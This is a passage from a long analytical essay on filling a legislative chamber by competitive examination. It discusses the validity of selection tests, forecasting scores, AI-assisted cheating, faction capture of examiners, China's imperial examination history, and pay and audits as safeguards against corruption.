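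The table gives the 1998 and 2022 estimates for several methods, and the expected performance of the top 1 percent based on the 2022 estimates. The last column shows how many standard deviations the average score of Black Americans is below that of white Americans.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Expected performance of top 1% | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
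| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale. Structured interviews predict much better than informal conversations, so Wang should care about the list of questions at least as much as the screen. However, their predictive validity ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 percent of settings, so a careless copy of a good interview may predict very little.

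The best methods also tend to be specific to the job, which counts somewhat against a general test of cleverness. A test for legislators could give candidates a draft bill with a loophole, two contradictory expert reports, and three hours to write amendments.

Several psychologists reject the lower estimates. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, thinks they depend on too many subjective decisions. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that the estimates lead to paradoxes. They also return to the studies that produced the 0.51 figure, which examined a test that American unemployment offices used to refer people to employers. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when these critics and three others published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

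Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer an explanation that could partly reconcile the two camps. For *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity*, they analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the share of variation in performance accounted for by ability scores fell from as much as 42.3 percent to as little as 2.6 percent. They attribute the fall to education, because employers now ask for degrees and applicants for a given job have therefore become more alike before anyone tests them. An examination open to every adult over forty would draw a more varied field, so an ability test might work better than the recent figures suggest, though it might not if mostly graduates apply.

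None of these studies measures legislating. They usually compare test scores with a rating of overall job performance, and often don't report what the raters took into account. A legislator has no manager to give such a rating, and colleagues from opposing parties would rate the same speech very differently. The true correlation between test scores and performance in a legislature could be 0.4 or zero, and if it is zero, Li is right about the lottery.

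Outperforming the average candidate is also too low a standard for the chamber's members, who would have to be better than politicians. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found that elected Swedish men had scored well above average on the ability and leadership tests the army gave conscripts. At least in Sweden, elections already select for some of the qualities an examination would test.

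### Forecasting records as a test

Examiners could instead ask candidates to predict events and mark the predictions once the outcomes are known. Nobody's political opinions would then affect the marking, and looking ahead is a large part of an examined chamber's purpose.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did little better on average than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. They were no more accurate inside their specialism than outside it. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Wang could cite these findings in his defence of generalists. The findings also suggest that choosing members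 by professional reputation would be a mistake.

In a later series of tournaments funded by the US intelligence agencies, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people do forecast well year after year. They called the top 2 percent "superforecasters", and about 70 percent of them stayed in the top group the following year, far more than expected by chance.

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the squared error. If a candidate gives an event a probability of *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² when it happens and *p*² when it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who really thinks the chance is *q* expects a score of

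*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*, and candidates do best by giving their honest opinion.

Forecasting questions give candidates a reason to gamble when only the top few get a seat. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If several thousand candidates gamble by answering every question with 0 or 100 percent, a few will probably get a perfect score and beat every careful forecaster. Examiners would need hundreds of questions to make gambling hopeless.

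A more serious difficulty is that members should think decades ahead, but an examination can only score forecasts that come due before the seats are filled. Bell's sealed results would leave twenty-five years to score forecasts, though he doesn't mention this use. Forecasting also tests only beliefs about what will happen, so someone with terrible values could get a perfect score.

Forecasting records can also mislead when the world changes quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked in a 2022 tournament whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the probability at 2.3 percent and AI experts at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute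 reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. A forecasting record is probably worth including as one of several examination papers, with questions from many fields and some about trends that may not continue.

### Who gets in

Wang expects examinations to bring in more women than elections do, perhaps half the chamber, without a quota. Blind marking should help. But preparing for a hard examination at forty takes a lot of evenings, and women still do most of the childcare almost everywhere. The number of women who apply may therefore matter more than how fairly examiners mark their papers.

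Class raises a similar problem. Bell cites historical work on imperial China suggesting that examinations often let poor families rise and made established ones fall, and he notes that blindly graded tests have helped people move up in France, Britain and the United States. Wang's visitor praises France's École nationale d'administration, which selected future leaders by competitive examination. But President Macron replaced the school at the start of 2022, partly because so few of its students came from working-class families.

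Paid coaching is one way money can affect the results of a blind examination. Sackett and colleagues point out that studying raises scores on knowledge tests more than on ability tests. They consider this an advantage, because an employer can tell people who fail how to improve. But it also favours anyone who can afford a tutor and a year off work. Banning tutors is unlikely to work. After China outlawed for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021, much of it continued in secret. The state could instead publish past papers with marked answers, run free courses, and pay people who pass the first stage to take a few months' leave.

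A gap in average scores between ethnic groups produces a larger relative gap in pass rates when the pass mark is higher. If 1 in 100 white American candidates passed and the groups' scores were equally spread out, about 1 in 1,100 Black candidates would pass with the 0.79 gap on ability tests, and about 1 in 190 with the 0.23 gap on structured interviews. The causes can't be inferred from the gaps and may include worse schools, but a chamber selected on the ability test alone would hardly look representative.

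Dropping the ability test reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Sackett and colleagues found that six methods combined, including an ability test, a structured interview and an integrity test, had a correlation of 0.61 with job performance. Without the ability test it was 0.56, which lowers the expected performance of the top 1 percent from 1.63 to 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) concludes that the debate about trading accuracy against diversity should now turn to the other methods. But an examined chamber could not interview a million people, so it would need a written paper first, and any gap between groups on that paper would affect who reaches the interview.

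Bell would allow China's minorities to adapt the examination, so Tibetans could have a component on Buddhism and the Tibetan language. This seems fair, but scores on different versions would no longer be comparable, and Wang uses scores to decide which new members get first choice of policy field.

### Cheating with AI

Exam security has become harder since 1999. Experts who had or were studying for doctorates in the subject got about 65 percent right on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023. By late 2025 the best AI systems scored above 90 percent on its most widely used subset. A candidate with a hidden phone could therefore do very well in Wang's first stage. During China's university entrance examinations in June 2025, Chinese technology companies stopped their chatbots from reading photographs of questions. A government can ask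 companies to do this for a few days, but it can't switch off a model that runs on somebody's own computer.

Wang's interview is especially vulnerable to cheating. If the candidate sits out of sight and types, the interviewers can't tell whether the answers come from the candidate, another person or an AI system. The solution is to have invigilators watch the candidate and leave all the marking to interviewers who never see the candidate. Forecasting contests are even more vulnerable, because they last for months and nobody can supervise them. Candidates could copy an AI system's probabilities, and their scores would then be a poor measure of their own judgement.

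Members will have AI systems in office, so banning these systems from every paper would make the examination less like the job. In one paper, candidates could read a fluent AI-written briefing and identify a few serious mistakes in it. This would test a skill legislators need, though the examiners would have to check that another AI system couldn't find the mistakes just as easily.

### Signs that a paper selects the wrong people

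Checking whether members with higher scores do better work is a weaker test of the examination than it seems, because it includes only people who were selected, which is also why employers' data need correcting. Everyone in the chamber scored in the top 1 percent, so a correlation of 0.51 among all candidates would shrink to about 0.18 among members, and 0.31 to about 0.10. The chamber would learn more by paying a few hundred randomly chosen applicants to do the same exercises as its new members, such as amending a bill, and having outsiders mark the results without knowing who wrote them. If the members do no better than the applicants, the examination isn't working.

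Other signs appear earlier:

- Candidates who retake the paper after a commercial course gain far more than those who retake it without one.
- Essays start to share an outline, examples and even phrases, and markers go on rewarding them.
- Two markers often give the same ethics essay very different marks, or one marker's favourites keep turning out to be former students.
- Women, or people from poor regions, do well on the anonymous papers and badly at the one stage where somebody can see them.
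- An AI system that sits the paper under exam conditions would win a seat.
- Successful people in medicine, engineering or local government stop applying, and most of the candidates have spent years doing little except preparing.

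## Who controls the examination, and how a chamber ossifies

Someone has to notice when the examination selects the wrong people, and then rewrite it. The chamber's own members know the work, but they are unlikely to think the examination selects badly, because it selected them. When the idea of examining political leaders came up at Econlib (2007), an economics blog, one reader objected that incumbents would get to design the exam. A commenter in *Non standard politics*, a 2014 LessWrong thread where someone proposed replacing elections with tests, argued that experts who rule also decide what "expert" means, so a meritocracy may gradually turn into an aristocracy.

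A chamber ossifies when its selection system keeps choosing people like its present members and stops adapting. Bell's Professor Wang would have a committee of experts mark the examination, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to appoint the committee. Wang himself raised that objection to letting a panel hand out extra votes.

### A hereditary elite or a faction

A critic of the LessWrong proposal thought such systems commonly fail either because the people who do well become a hereditary aristocracy or because ideological fanatics take over. Fanatics can take over because they hire only each other, while fair-minded selectors will hire a fanatic who is competent.

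The proposer had left interviews out of the examination for exactly this reason, since an interviewer can find out what a candidate believes. He might allow them elsewhere in government, but never for the people who oversee the examinations. He was less worried about aristocracy, unless the rich could one day buy brain implants or select embryos for intelligence. (Private tutors seem a more immediate problem.)

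The critic also suggested an unquestionable core of rules to protect selection on merit. The proposer disliked making anything irrevocable and preferred a core that a 90 percent vote could change. Besides impeachment by the citizens, he suggested barring the people who decide the tests from changing their own part of the government.

These remedies have drawbacks. Structured interviews predict job performance comparatively well, so a chamber that bans them gives up accuracy to keep factions out. Ke, Hong and Zheng (柯, 洪 and 郑, 2023), in *“任人唯贤”的制度悖论*, found the same kind of conflict in the Ming dynasty's examinations. Using records of 12,752 successful candidates, they argue that a centralised system can't fully achieve fairness, anonymity and effectiveness together. The 90 percent rule also protects bad examinations as well as good ones, because anyone with slightly more than a tenth of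 the votes can block a correction. Impeachment removes the people in office but leaves in place the examination that selected them.

### A faction among the examiners

Some arithmetic shows when the takeover argument works. Suppose the members of each intake examine the candidates for the next one and then step down as examiners. A faction has 20 percent of the examiners and 20 percent of the candidates, and all candidates are equally able. Each examiner fills the same number of seats. Neutral examiners ignore factions, so 20 percent of the people they choose belong to this one. If *x* is the faction's share of the examiners, and its examiners give a proportion *f* of their places to their own side, its share of the next intake is

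0.2(1 − *x*) + *fx*.

If the faction's examiners favour their own side two to one, *f* is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. The faction gets 22.7 percent of the next intake and never rises much above 23 percent, because the neutral examiners still choose its candidates in proportion to their numbers. If its examiners choose only their own side, *f* is 1, and the faction gets 36 percent, then 49, then 59. It has a majority after three intakes, or about twenty years with Bell's seven-year terms.

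The critic is right about fanatics, but ordinary bias does much less damage. The faction would win a majority only if its examiners gave more than 80 percent of their places to their own side, which means favouring it by more than sixteen to one.

This reassuring result assumes that the faction always supplies 20 percent of the candidates, which probably won't last. People will notice who gets in, and some will join the faction or pretend to, while others will stop applying. If the faction's share of each new pool of candidates equals its share of the last intake, favouring its own two to one gives it a majority by the seventh intake, and that majority keeps growing.

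| What happens | Intake 1 | Intake 2 | Intake 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction's examiners favour their own two to one | 22.7% | 23.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| The same, but the pool of candidates copies the last intake | 22.7% | 25.9% | 29.9% | Nearly everyone |
| They want only their own, but blind marking lets them fill only half their places that way | 28% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| They choose only their own | 36% | 49% | 59% | Nearly everyone |

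Blind marking helps because an examiner can't favour allies without recognising them. If faction members fill half their places with allies and the other half in proportion to the pool, as in the third row, the faction stays well short of a majority. Machine-marked multiple-choice papers remove the marker's discretion, but whoever writes the questions also decides which answers are right.

Even with blind marking, examiners can see a candidate's opinions. In imperial China, clerks recopied every essay before marking so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting (Bai and Jia, *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, 2015). Tsurunari (2012) retells an anecdote in which the Ming philosopher Wang Yangming was lecturing at a temple and fiercely criticising Zhu Xi, whose twelfth-century readings of the classics had become official. An old monk asked whether he hadn't followed Zhu Xi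 in his own examination essays. Wang said that he had to, because the state required it, and that he would have failed if he had written what he thought. The story may well be invented, since it comes from a writer who disliked Wang's philosophy and had heard it as a boy from an elderly scholar. It is still believable that candidates would write things they didn't believe in order to pass, and a chamber could check this by asking new members, anonymously, whether they had believed their own essays.

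### How the imperial syllabus changed

Zhu Xi's school had taken over the syllabus without filling the examiners' posts with its own followers. Earlier, in the late eleventh century, the councillor Wang Anshi had tried to impose changes from above. To support his reforms, he sought to introduce into the schools and examinations new commentaries on the classics and a dictionary that redefined many characters. His peers resisted fiercely, and later officials treated the episode as a warning, according to Inference's *The Chinese Civil Examinations*.

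Zhu Xi's followers had more success by spreading their ideas among candidates. In the late twelfth century the government banned the distinctive language of their movement, which was filling the examination halls. It endorsed his interpretations in the 1210s and 1220s, and again in the early 1300s. In between, his students had written preparation materials that fitted his ideas to the conventions of the papers. Examiners at the time served on temporary assignments, so rotating examiners does not stop candidates from bringing a doctrine with them. This case resembles the second row of the table more than the fourth.

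Once in place, the doctrine lasted. Elman (2014), in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900*, describes it as an orthodoxy that millions of candidates mastered over five centuries. Yasheng Huang (2023), in *The Exam that Broke Society*, cites Elman's figure of some 400,000 characters and phrases in the Confucian classics, and adds that boys began memorisation drills as young as three to five.

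The system adapted more than its reputation suggests. Officials dropped poetry in 1370 and brought it back in 1756, and the policy questions followed new scholarship in the eighteenth century. Inference reports recent work by Alexander Des Forges on the "eight-legged essay", which twentieth-century reformers mocked for its rigid parallel sections. He found that examiners looked for originality and for candidates who broke the conventions in interesting ways. But some changes mainly made the papers harder or the marking quicker. From 1787 candidates had to know all five main classics instead of one, because there were too many candidates. Elman adds that examiners eventually had no time to read each essay carefully, and that the final rankings were haphazard.

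People inside the system complained about it long before it ended. Huang Zongxi's *Waiting for the Dawn* (明夷待访录), from 1663, has a long chapter on how to select officials. An epitaph quoted by Shi (施, 2024) in *試論清初四大儒的經制嘉謨* records his wider complaint about Ming learning, that scholars repeated the dregs of earlier masters' recorded sayings and never opened the classics themselves. The examinations continued for 242 years after the book, so having intelligent critics is not much of a safeguard.

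One LessWrong commenter thought this missed the system's purpose, which was partly to reserve important posts for people who had absorbed the culture and agreed with it. Elman's account supports the commenter, since the dynasty wanted loyal officials whose values would keep it in power. Such conformity may be useful to a ruler, but it would be a serious defect in a chamber whose job is to disagree with the government when it is wrong.

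### Quotas and family background

Candidates from the wealthy south did so well that in 1425 the government reserved 40 percent of the highest degrees for the north. A year later it changed the split to 55 percent for the south, 35 for the north and 10 for a new central region. Bai and Jia found that each prefecture's entry-level quota stayed almost fixed under the Qing, the last dynasty, regardless of changes in its population.

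Chou (周), in *明清科舉考生數與錄取人數失衡問題的因應對策之分析*, analyses the choice the government faced as the number of candidates grew under fixed quotas. It could pass few people and create a crowd of disappointed men, or pass many and create officials with nothing to do. The government mainly responded by adding tests, so that three stages became seven. He Huaihong (何懷宏, 1997) argues in *人累科舉* that the examinations became more exhausting, both across the centuries and within each dynasty, and that luck came to play a larger part. His examples include Shen Deqian, who won the top degree at 68, and Zhang Jian, who won it at 42 after spending a total of 180 days in examination halls.

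To test whether the examinations produced a hereditary elite, historians first counted the graduates who had no official among their fathers, grandfathers and great-grandfathers. *Inference* gives their share as more than 50 percent under the Southern Song (1127–1279), 49.5 percent under the Ming and 37.6 percent under the Qing. By this measure, the examinations were surprisingly open but became less so.

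The count leaves out uncles, in-laws and rich merchants, so it makes the system look more open than it was. Elman notes that peasants, artisans and traders made up about 90 percent of the population but were missing from the highest graduates, because only families with money could afford years of private teaching in classical Chinese. The state never aimed to turn peasants into officials. He prefers to speak of a circulation of elites, in which merchant, military and gentry families changed places.

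Still, the examination should be compared with what came before it. Wen, Wang and Hout (2024), in *Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose*, used 3,640 tomb epitaphs from the Tang dynasty (618–907) and found that aristocratic pedigree mattered less over time. Once a man had passed, his father's status had no bearing on the rank he reached, according to *China's medieval Tang dynasty had a surprising level of social mobility* (2024), a summary from New York University. Men with epitaphs like these were already elite, so the finding is little evidence about farmers. By the Qing, a father's rank strongly affected his son's appointment and career, according to Inference. An examination that breaks up one aristocracy can apparently help to sustain a different one later.

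Under the Qing, people could also bypass the examination by buying a degree. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* shows that between 1764 and 1871 the share of officials who had bought their degrees rose from less than a quarter to nearly half, while the examination system hardly changed.

### Abolition and its effects

The Qing court abolished the examinations in September 1905, after a series of military defeats and just after Japan, which had modernised its schools, beat Russia. The court argued in its edict that students would never take the new schools seriously while they could still hope for a degree through the examinations.

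Bai and Jia used the old quotas to test whether abolition caused unrest. People in prefectures with large quotas for their population had the most to lose, so any unrest it caused should have been greater there. Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 registered revolutionaries from 1900 to 1906. After abolition, a prefecture with a quota one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have people join the revolutionaries, compared with an average probability of about 16 percent. It was also about five percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended imperial rule. Quotas had no such effect on the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, so these prefectures weren't simply more rebellious. In the published version, Bai and Jia (2016) conclude that the most likely explanation is the number of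 would-be elites whose prospects disappeared.

*The Making of Bad Gentry* connects the abolition of the imperial examination to protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911, arguing that gentry who could no longer hope for promotion had less reason to behave well. Abolition also had benefits, and Ying Bai's *Farewell to Confucianism* (2019) describes its modernising effect.

A chamber with a few hundred seats filled by examination would disappoint far fewer people than the imperial system did, and those who failed could still run for the elected house. But the lesson about timing probably still applies. If candidates spend years preparing, suddenly changing the syllabus gives thousands of clever people a grievance, and fear of this can keep a bad syllabus in place.

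### The French school and Taiwan's examination branch

France founded the École nationale d'administration in 1945 partly to fix a civil service that had ossified. Before the war, the most prestigious parts of the service had run their own entrance examinations and recruited heavily from well-off Parisian families. The new school held one national competition and ranked its graduates, and the top ones could choose the best posts. But the school came to have much the same reputation as the old system, and Macron, himself a graduate, replaced it.

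Its successor, the Institut national du service public, still selects by competitive examination, and France has added a separate competition for students from poorer families. The French case is encouraging in one respect, because an elected president could change the system without a revolution. If a constitution gave an examined chamber full control of its own examination, nobody outside the chamber could change the examination without one.

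Taiwan gives control of examinations to a separate branch of government, the Examination Yuan, which descends from Sun Yat-sen's plan. The country's parties disagree about whether to keep it. It examines future civil servants and people entering licensed professions such as law and medicine, but not legislators. The president nominates its members, the legislature confirms them, and the constitution requires them to act independently of party. For each examination, the Yuan sets up a board to write the questions and mark the papers, which dissolves when the work is finished. The Control Yuan, another separate branch that investigates officials, sends people to watch how the board handles the papers.

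This arrangement prevents ministries from examining the candidates they will employ, and an examined chamber could copy it fairly easily. The arrangement has two weaknesses. The members' terms all begin together, so a president whose party controls the legislature can fill every seat at once, which staggered terms would prevent. The question-writers are also often academics, so whatever most professors believe about a subject tends to become the right answer.

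### Comparing the remedies

**Examiners drawn by lot.** Henry Tuttle, who spent about thirty years in the casino business, suggests in *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* that a randomly selected panel might help to decide what counts as merit. He thinks permanent bodies deform over time whoever sits in them, so he would give binding decisions on laws to temporary panels that do one job and dissolve. In the example above, if a lottery picked all the examiners from a population in which the faction has 20 percent, the faction would get only 36 percent of every intake, even if its examiners chose only their own. If the lottery picked half the examiners and the last intake supplied the rest, the faction would level off at about 47 percent. But randomly chosen citizens can't mark an essay on bank regulation, and a lottery among qualified people needs a definition of "qualified". A reasonable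 division would have citizens drawn by lot approve what the examination tests, and people drawn by lot from several professions mark it.

In outside moderation, people with no connection to the chamber re-mark a random sample of scripts, as external examiners do in British universities. Large differences between their marks and the original ones would expose favouritism or exhaustion. This check is inexpensive and should detect a faction's influence on the marking early. It won't reveal mistakes that the moderators share with the original examiners, so some moderators should come from other countries or from fields neglected in the syllabus.

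An expiry date would make the syllabus lapse after, say, ten years unless a body other than the chamber renewed it. People who wanted to keep the old syllabus would then have to make the case for it, which Huang Zongxi would presumably have welcomed. But renewal can become a formality, and an elected house might use the deadline to demand a syllabus that favours its own supporters. Announcing changes several years ahead would be fairer to candidates already preparing.

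Examiners can set a pass mark and fill the seats by lottery from the candidates who reach it. No examiner can then guarantee a seat to a friend, and candidates have less reason to pay a tutor for the last few marks. But a lottery does not correct a biased pass list, since a faction with 59 percent of the passes gets, on average, 59 percent of the seats. It also lowers the quality of members somewhat. If test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.31, members drawn at random from the top 10 percent would average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean candidate in performance, compared with 0.83 for the top 1 percent.

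Outside moderation is the easiest of these to defend, because it costs little and does no harm if no faction exists. It should be paired with an expiry date, since moderators check the marking and not the syllabus. The case for a lottery depends on how much one trusts the test.

### Early signs of ossification

- Most of the examiners are current or former members of the chamber, or people who taught them.
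- The share of new members with a relative in the chamber, or a parent in a handful of professions, rises for several intakes in a row.
- The syllabus keeps getting longer, and nothing ever leaves it.
- Successful candidates are older each time and have made more attempts.
- In anonymous surveys, many new members admit that they wrote what they thought the examiners wanted.
- Schools and universities stop teaching anything that the paper doesn't test. Elman describes how China's official schools became little more than waiting rooms for candidates.
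- Appointments, exemptions or purchased places grow while the examination stays as it was.
- Most members say in private that the paper needs changing, but every proposal falls just short of the required majority.

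## Terms, pay and audits against corruption

Even a well-run examination tests people before they have power, and some may turn dishonest once they have it. Elected politicians who do so risk losing the next election, but members of an examined chamber never face voters. In Bell's dialogue, the American visitor suggests that people who know they will be out of a job in seven or eight years might spend that time plundering the treasury.

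In reply, Professor Wang proposes several safeguards: a single term, high salaries, televised debates, a free press, limits on lobbying after members leave, a higher minimum age and an audit at the end of the term.

### A single term

The visitor's first worry is that members with lifetime seats would become arrogant and corrupt. Wang cites US Supreme Court judges, who serve for life and whom he considers perhaps the least corrupt people in American politics. In 2023, however, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Justice Clarence Thomas had for years accepted luxury travel from a billionaire without declaring it. In any case, Wang accepts that legislators have more room for abuse than judges, and settles on terms of seven or eight years.

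A single term limits how long a corrupt member can do damage, but it also removes the hope of re-election as a reason to behave well. Brazil provides some evidence on how much this matters. Its mayors can serve at most two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run again. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the early audit reports and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who couldn't.

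Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, repeated the comparison with all 2,197 audits up to 2015, using GPT-4 to extract the findings from about 185,000 pages. The effect was smaller, and it was statistically significant on only one of their three measures. It was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and large again from 2013 to 2015. They think the courts are probably part of the explanation. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected before or after, and expecting prosecution gives a mayor a reason to stay honest in either term.

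This is encouraging for an examination-selected chamber, whose members can face prosecution but not re-election. But the data cover only four electoral terms, and other things changed in Brazil during those years.

### Paying members more than they could earn elsewhere

Wang wants high salaries and cites Singapore, which pays its top politicians and civil servants more than any other country and has little corruption. Becker and Stigler (1974) gave the standard argument for this in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Officials who earn more than they could elsewhere lose the difference if they are caught and fired, so high pay can deter corruption even if it doesn't make them less greedy.

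Suppose a member earns $200,000 a year more than any other employer would pay, has five years left, and would have a 10 percent chance of being caught taking a bribe. Being caught would cost the member $1 million, so the expected loss is $100,000, and a smaller bribe isn't worth taking. With one year left, the expected loss is only $20,000. The deterrent is therefore weakest when members are about to leave and may be looking for their next source of income.

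A pension that members forfeit if they are caught helps with this problem. If it is worth $2 million, it adds $200,000 to the expected loss in every year of the term. In general, pay and pension deter bribes up to

*p*(*nw* + *P*),

where *p* is the probability of detection, *n* the number of years left, *w* the yearly premium and *P* the value of the pension.

| Years left | 10% detection, no pension | 10% detection, with pension | 30% detection, no pension | 30% detection, with pension |
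|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $140,000 | $340,000 | $420,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $60,000 | $660,000 |

The calculation leaves out discounting, so a dollar of pension in ten years counts the same as a dollar today. It also assumes that members who are caught keep the bribe and face no fine or prison sentence. A $1 million fine would raise every figure in the 10 percent columns by $100,000, provided the member could pay it. Many people would also refuse a bribe of any size.

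These sums are small compared with what a law can be worth to a company. If a vote is close, a company might need to bribe only ten members, which would cost $3 million at $300,000 each. The premium also varies by member. On a salary of $400,000, a former professor who could earn $100,000 elsewhere has a premium of $300,000, while a corporate lawyer who could earn $500,000 has none.

High pay would not cost the state much, since a $200,000 premium for 300 members comes to $60 million a year. Becker and Stigler also considered making officials post a bond when they start, which would reduce the cost further. But a bond would keep out candidates without savings, and an examined chamber is supposed to be open to them.

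### Evidence from hospital purchasing

*Pay for honesty?* (2008), a brief from the anti-corruption resource centre U4, describes research on 33 public hospitals in Buenos Aires. Their purchasing managers earned $1,295 a month on average, a premium of about $375 over what they could have expected in another job. The researchers compared the prices that hospitals paid for medical supplies and took unexplained differences as a sign of corruption. Managers with a larger premium did not pay lower prices. The city had data showing large deviations from market prices, but it had never investigated, disciplined or fired a purchasing manager. The probability of detection was effectively zero, so the premium could not deter corruption.

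*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky 2003) tracks the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose somewhat but stayed 10 percent below their old level. Managers' pay made no difference in the first phase, when they could expect the most intense auditing. Later, when auditing was moderate, 10 percent higher pay was associated with prices at least 2 percent lower. High pay therefore seems to complement auditing rather than replace it.

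Researchers found that Venezuelan hospitals with better-paid purchasing managers paid more for their supplies. Hospital staff put the chance of detecting graft at 31 percent, compared with 72 percent for unexcused absence, and 40 percent of the hospitals had never investigated possible graft. The researchers suspected that some directors and managers were colluding, in which case the high salaries were another way of taking money from the hospital. An examined chamber that set its own pay and investigated its own members could develop the same problem.

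Corruption is easier to detect in a hospital than in a legislature. Auditors can compare what two hospitals paid for the same supplies, but a vote has no market price, and a bribed member can usually give a respectable reason for voting that way. Even a 10 percent detection rate may be optimistic for a legislature.

Singapore has high salaries and stiff penalties, but it still has occasional scandals. In October 2024, a court there sentenced a former transport minister, S. Iswaran, to twelve months in prison for accepting gifts from businessmen and obstructing justice. The case also shows that the state is willing to prosecute a minister.

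### Publicity, and capture without bribes

Wang counts on the televised debates and a free press to expose corrupt members. Buenos Aires tried a similar approach when it published the prices its hospitals paid. U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption* concludes that publishing prices can reduce corruption but isn't enough unless the people responsible also risk punishment. Reporters therefore need a prosecutor who will act on what they find.

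Publicity also has a drawback that Wang doesn't mention, because a company that has promised a member something can check the recorded vote to see whether the member has kept the bargain.

In Hong Kong, the groups that elected legislators could control them without bribes by watching them closely, as the Chamber of Commerce showed when it rebuked its own member. These groups voted in functional constituencies, which were seats for professions and businesses. Doctors and dentists shared one seat, while teachers, lawyers, engineers and accountants each had their own. The largest block went to business interests such as the Chinese Gold and Silver Exchange. After the handover to China in 1997, professionals asked their representatives to protect their livelihoods rather than the wider community. None of this was illegal, and the members were arguably doing what their electors had chosen them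 to do.

Politicians also fought over who could vote in these constituencies. After the handover, the authorities removed about 2.5 million people from the rolls. The democratic parties wanted to abolish the system, but Bell notes that they opposed adding neighbourhood associations to the social welfare constituency, apparently because the new voters were less likely to support them. Under rules introduced in 2021, functional constituencies still fill 30 of the legislature's 90 seats.

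Members of an examination-selected chamber have no electors who can instruct or replace them, which is an advantage over Hong Kong's system. But their former colleagues could still influence them. Wang lets new members choose a policy field, and a banker will quite likely choose finance. If 300 members divide themselves among fifteen fields, the banks need to win over only about twenty people.

Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied old loyalties of this kind at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Staff hired from industry showed a bias when they reviewed company filings, according to the McCombs School of Business's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. The bias faded over several years as they lost their old professional identity, but several years is a large part of a member's seven-year term. The chamber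 could keep new members away from bills about their former industry for the first few years, but it would lose their expertise for that time.

### Lobbying without campaigns

Lobbyists also seek out people who never run for office, so a chamber whose members never raise campaign money would not necessarily be safe from them. *Revolving Door* (Shaw, 2026) describes a natural gas company, less than five months old, that was paying $380,000 a quarter for a lobbyist who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the US Interior Department until that spring. Such officials work for an elected president, so they aren't entirely removed from campaigns. But members of an examined chamber would also have something to sell, because they would vote on laws and, after leaving, know the colleagues who stayed.

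Wang's visitor also warns that a member who retires at fifty could become a power broker who sells access for cash. Wang would limit former members' lobbying for groups they had dealt with in office. In a note, Bell suggests that members might also have to disclose which interest groups they belong to and stay out of political parties.

Wang would also raise his original minimum age of thirty-five or forty by five or ten years, so that a seat comes at the end of a career. Someone who joined at the new minimum, between forty and fifty, and served seven or eight years would leave between forty-seven and fifty-eight, early enough for another well-paid job. Sealing the examination results until candidates reach fifty-five, as Bell suggests elsewhere, would work better, because members would leave at sixty-two or sixty-three. Hayek's solution for his own assembly was to offer retiring members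 honorary public posts such as lay judgeships.

Job offers are harder to police than bribes because no incriminating payment exists while the official is in office, and nobody may have made an explicit promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a firm can only promise a reward informally, because the law forbids a contract to exchange favours. The official has to trust the firm to follow through.

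Research suggests that the prospect of a job influences some American officials. Miller and Curry (2026) found that federal prosecutors who later left for private practice had treated corporate defendants more leniently than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. Part of the difference may arise because prosecutors who sympathise with business are more likely to leave.

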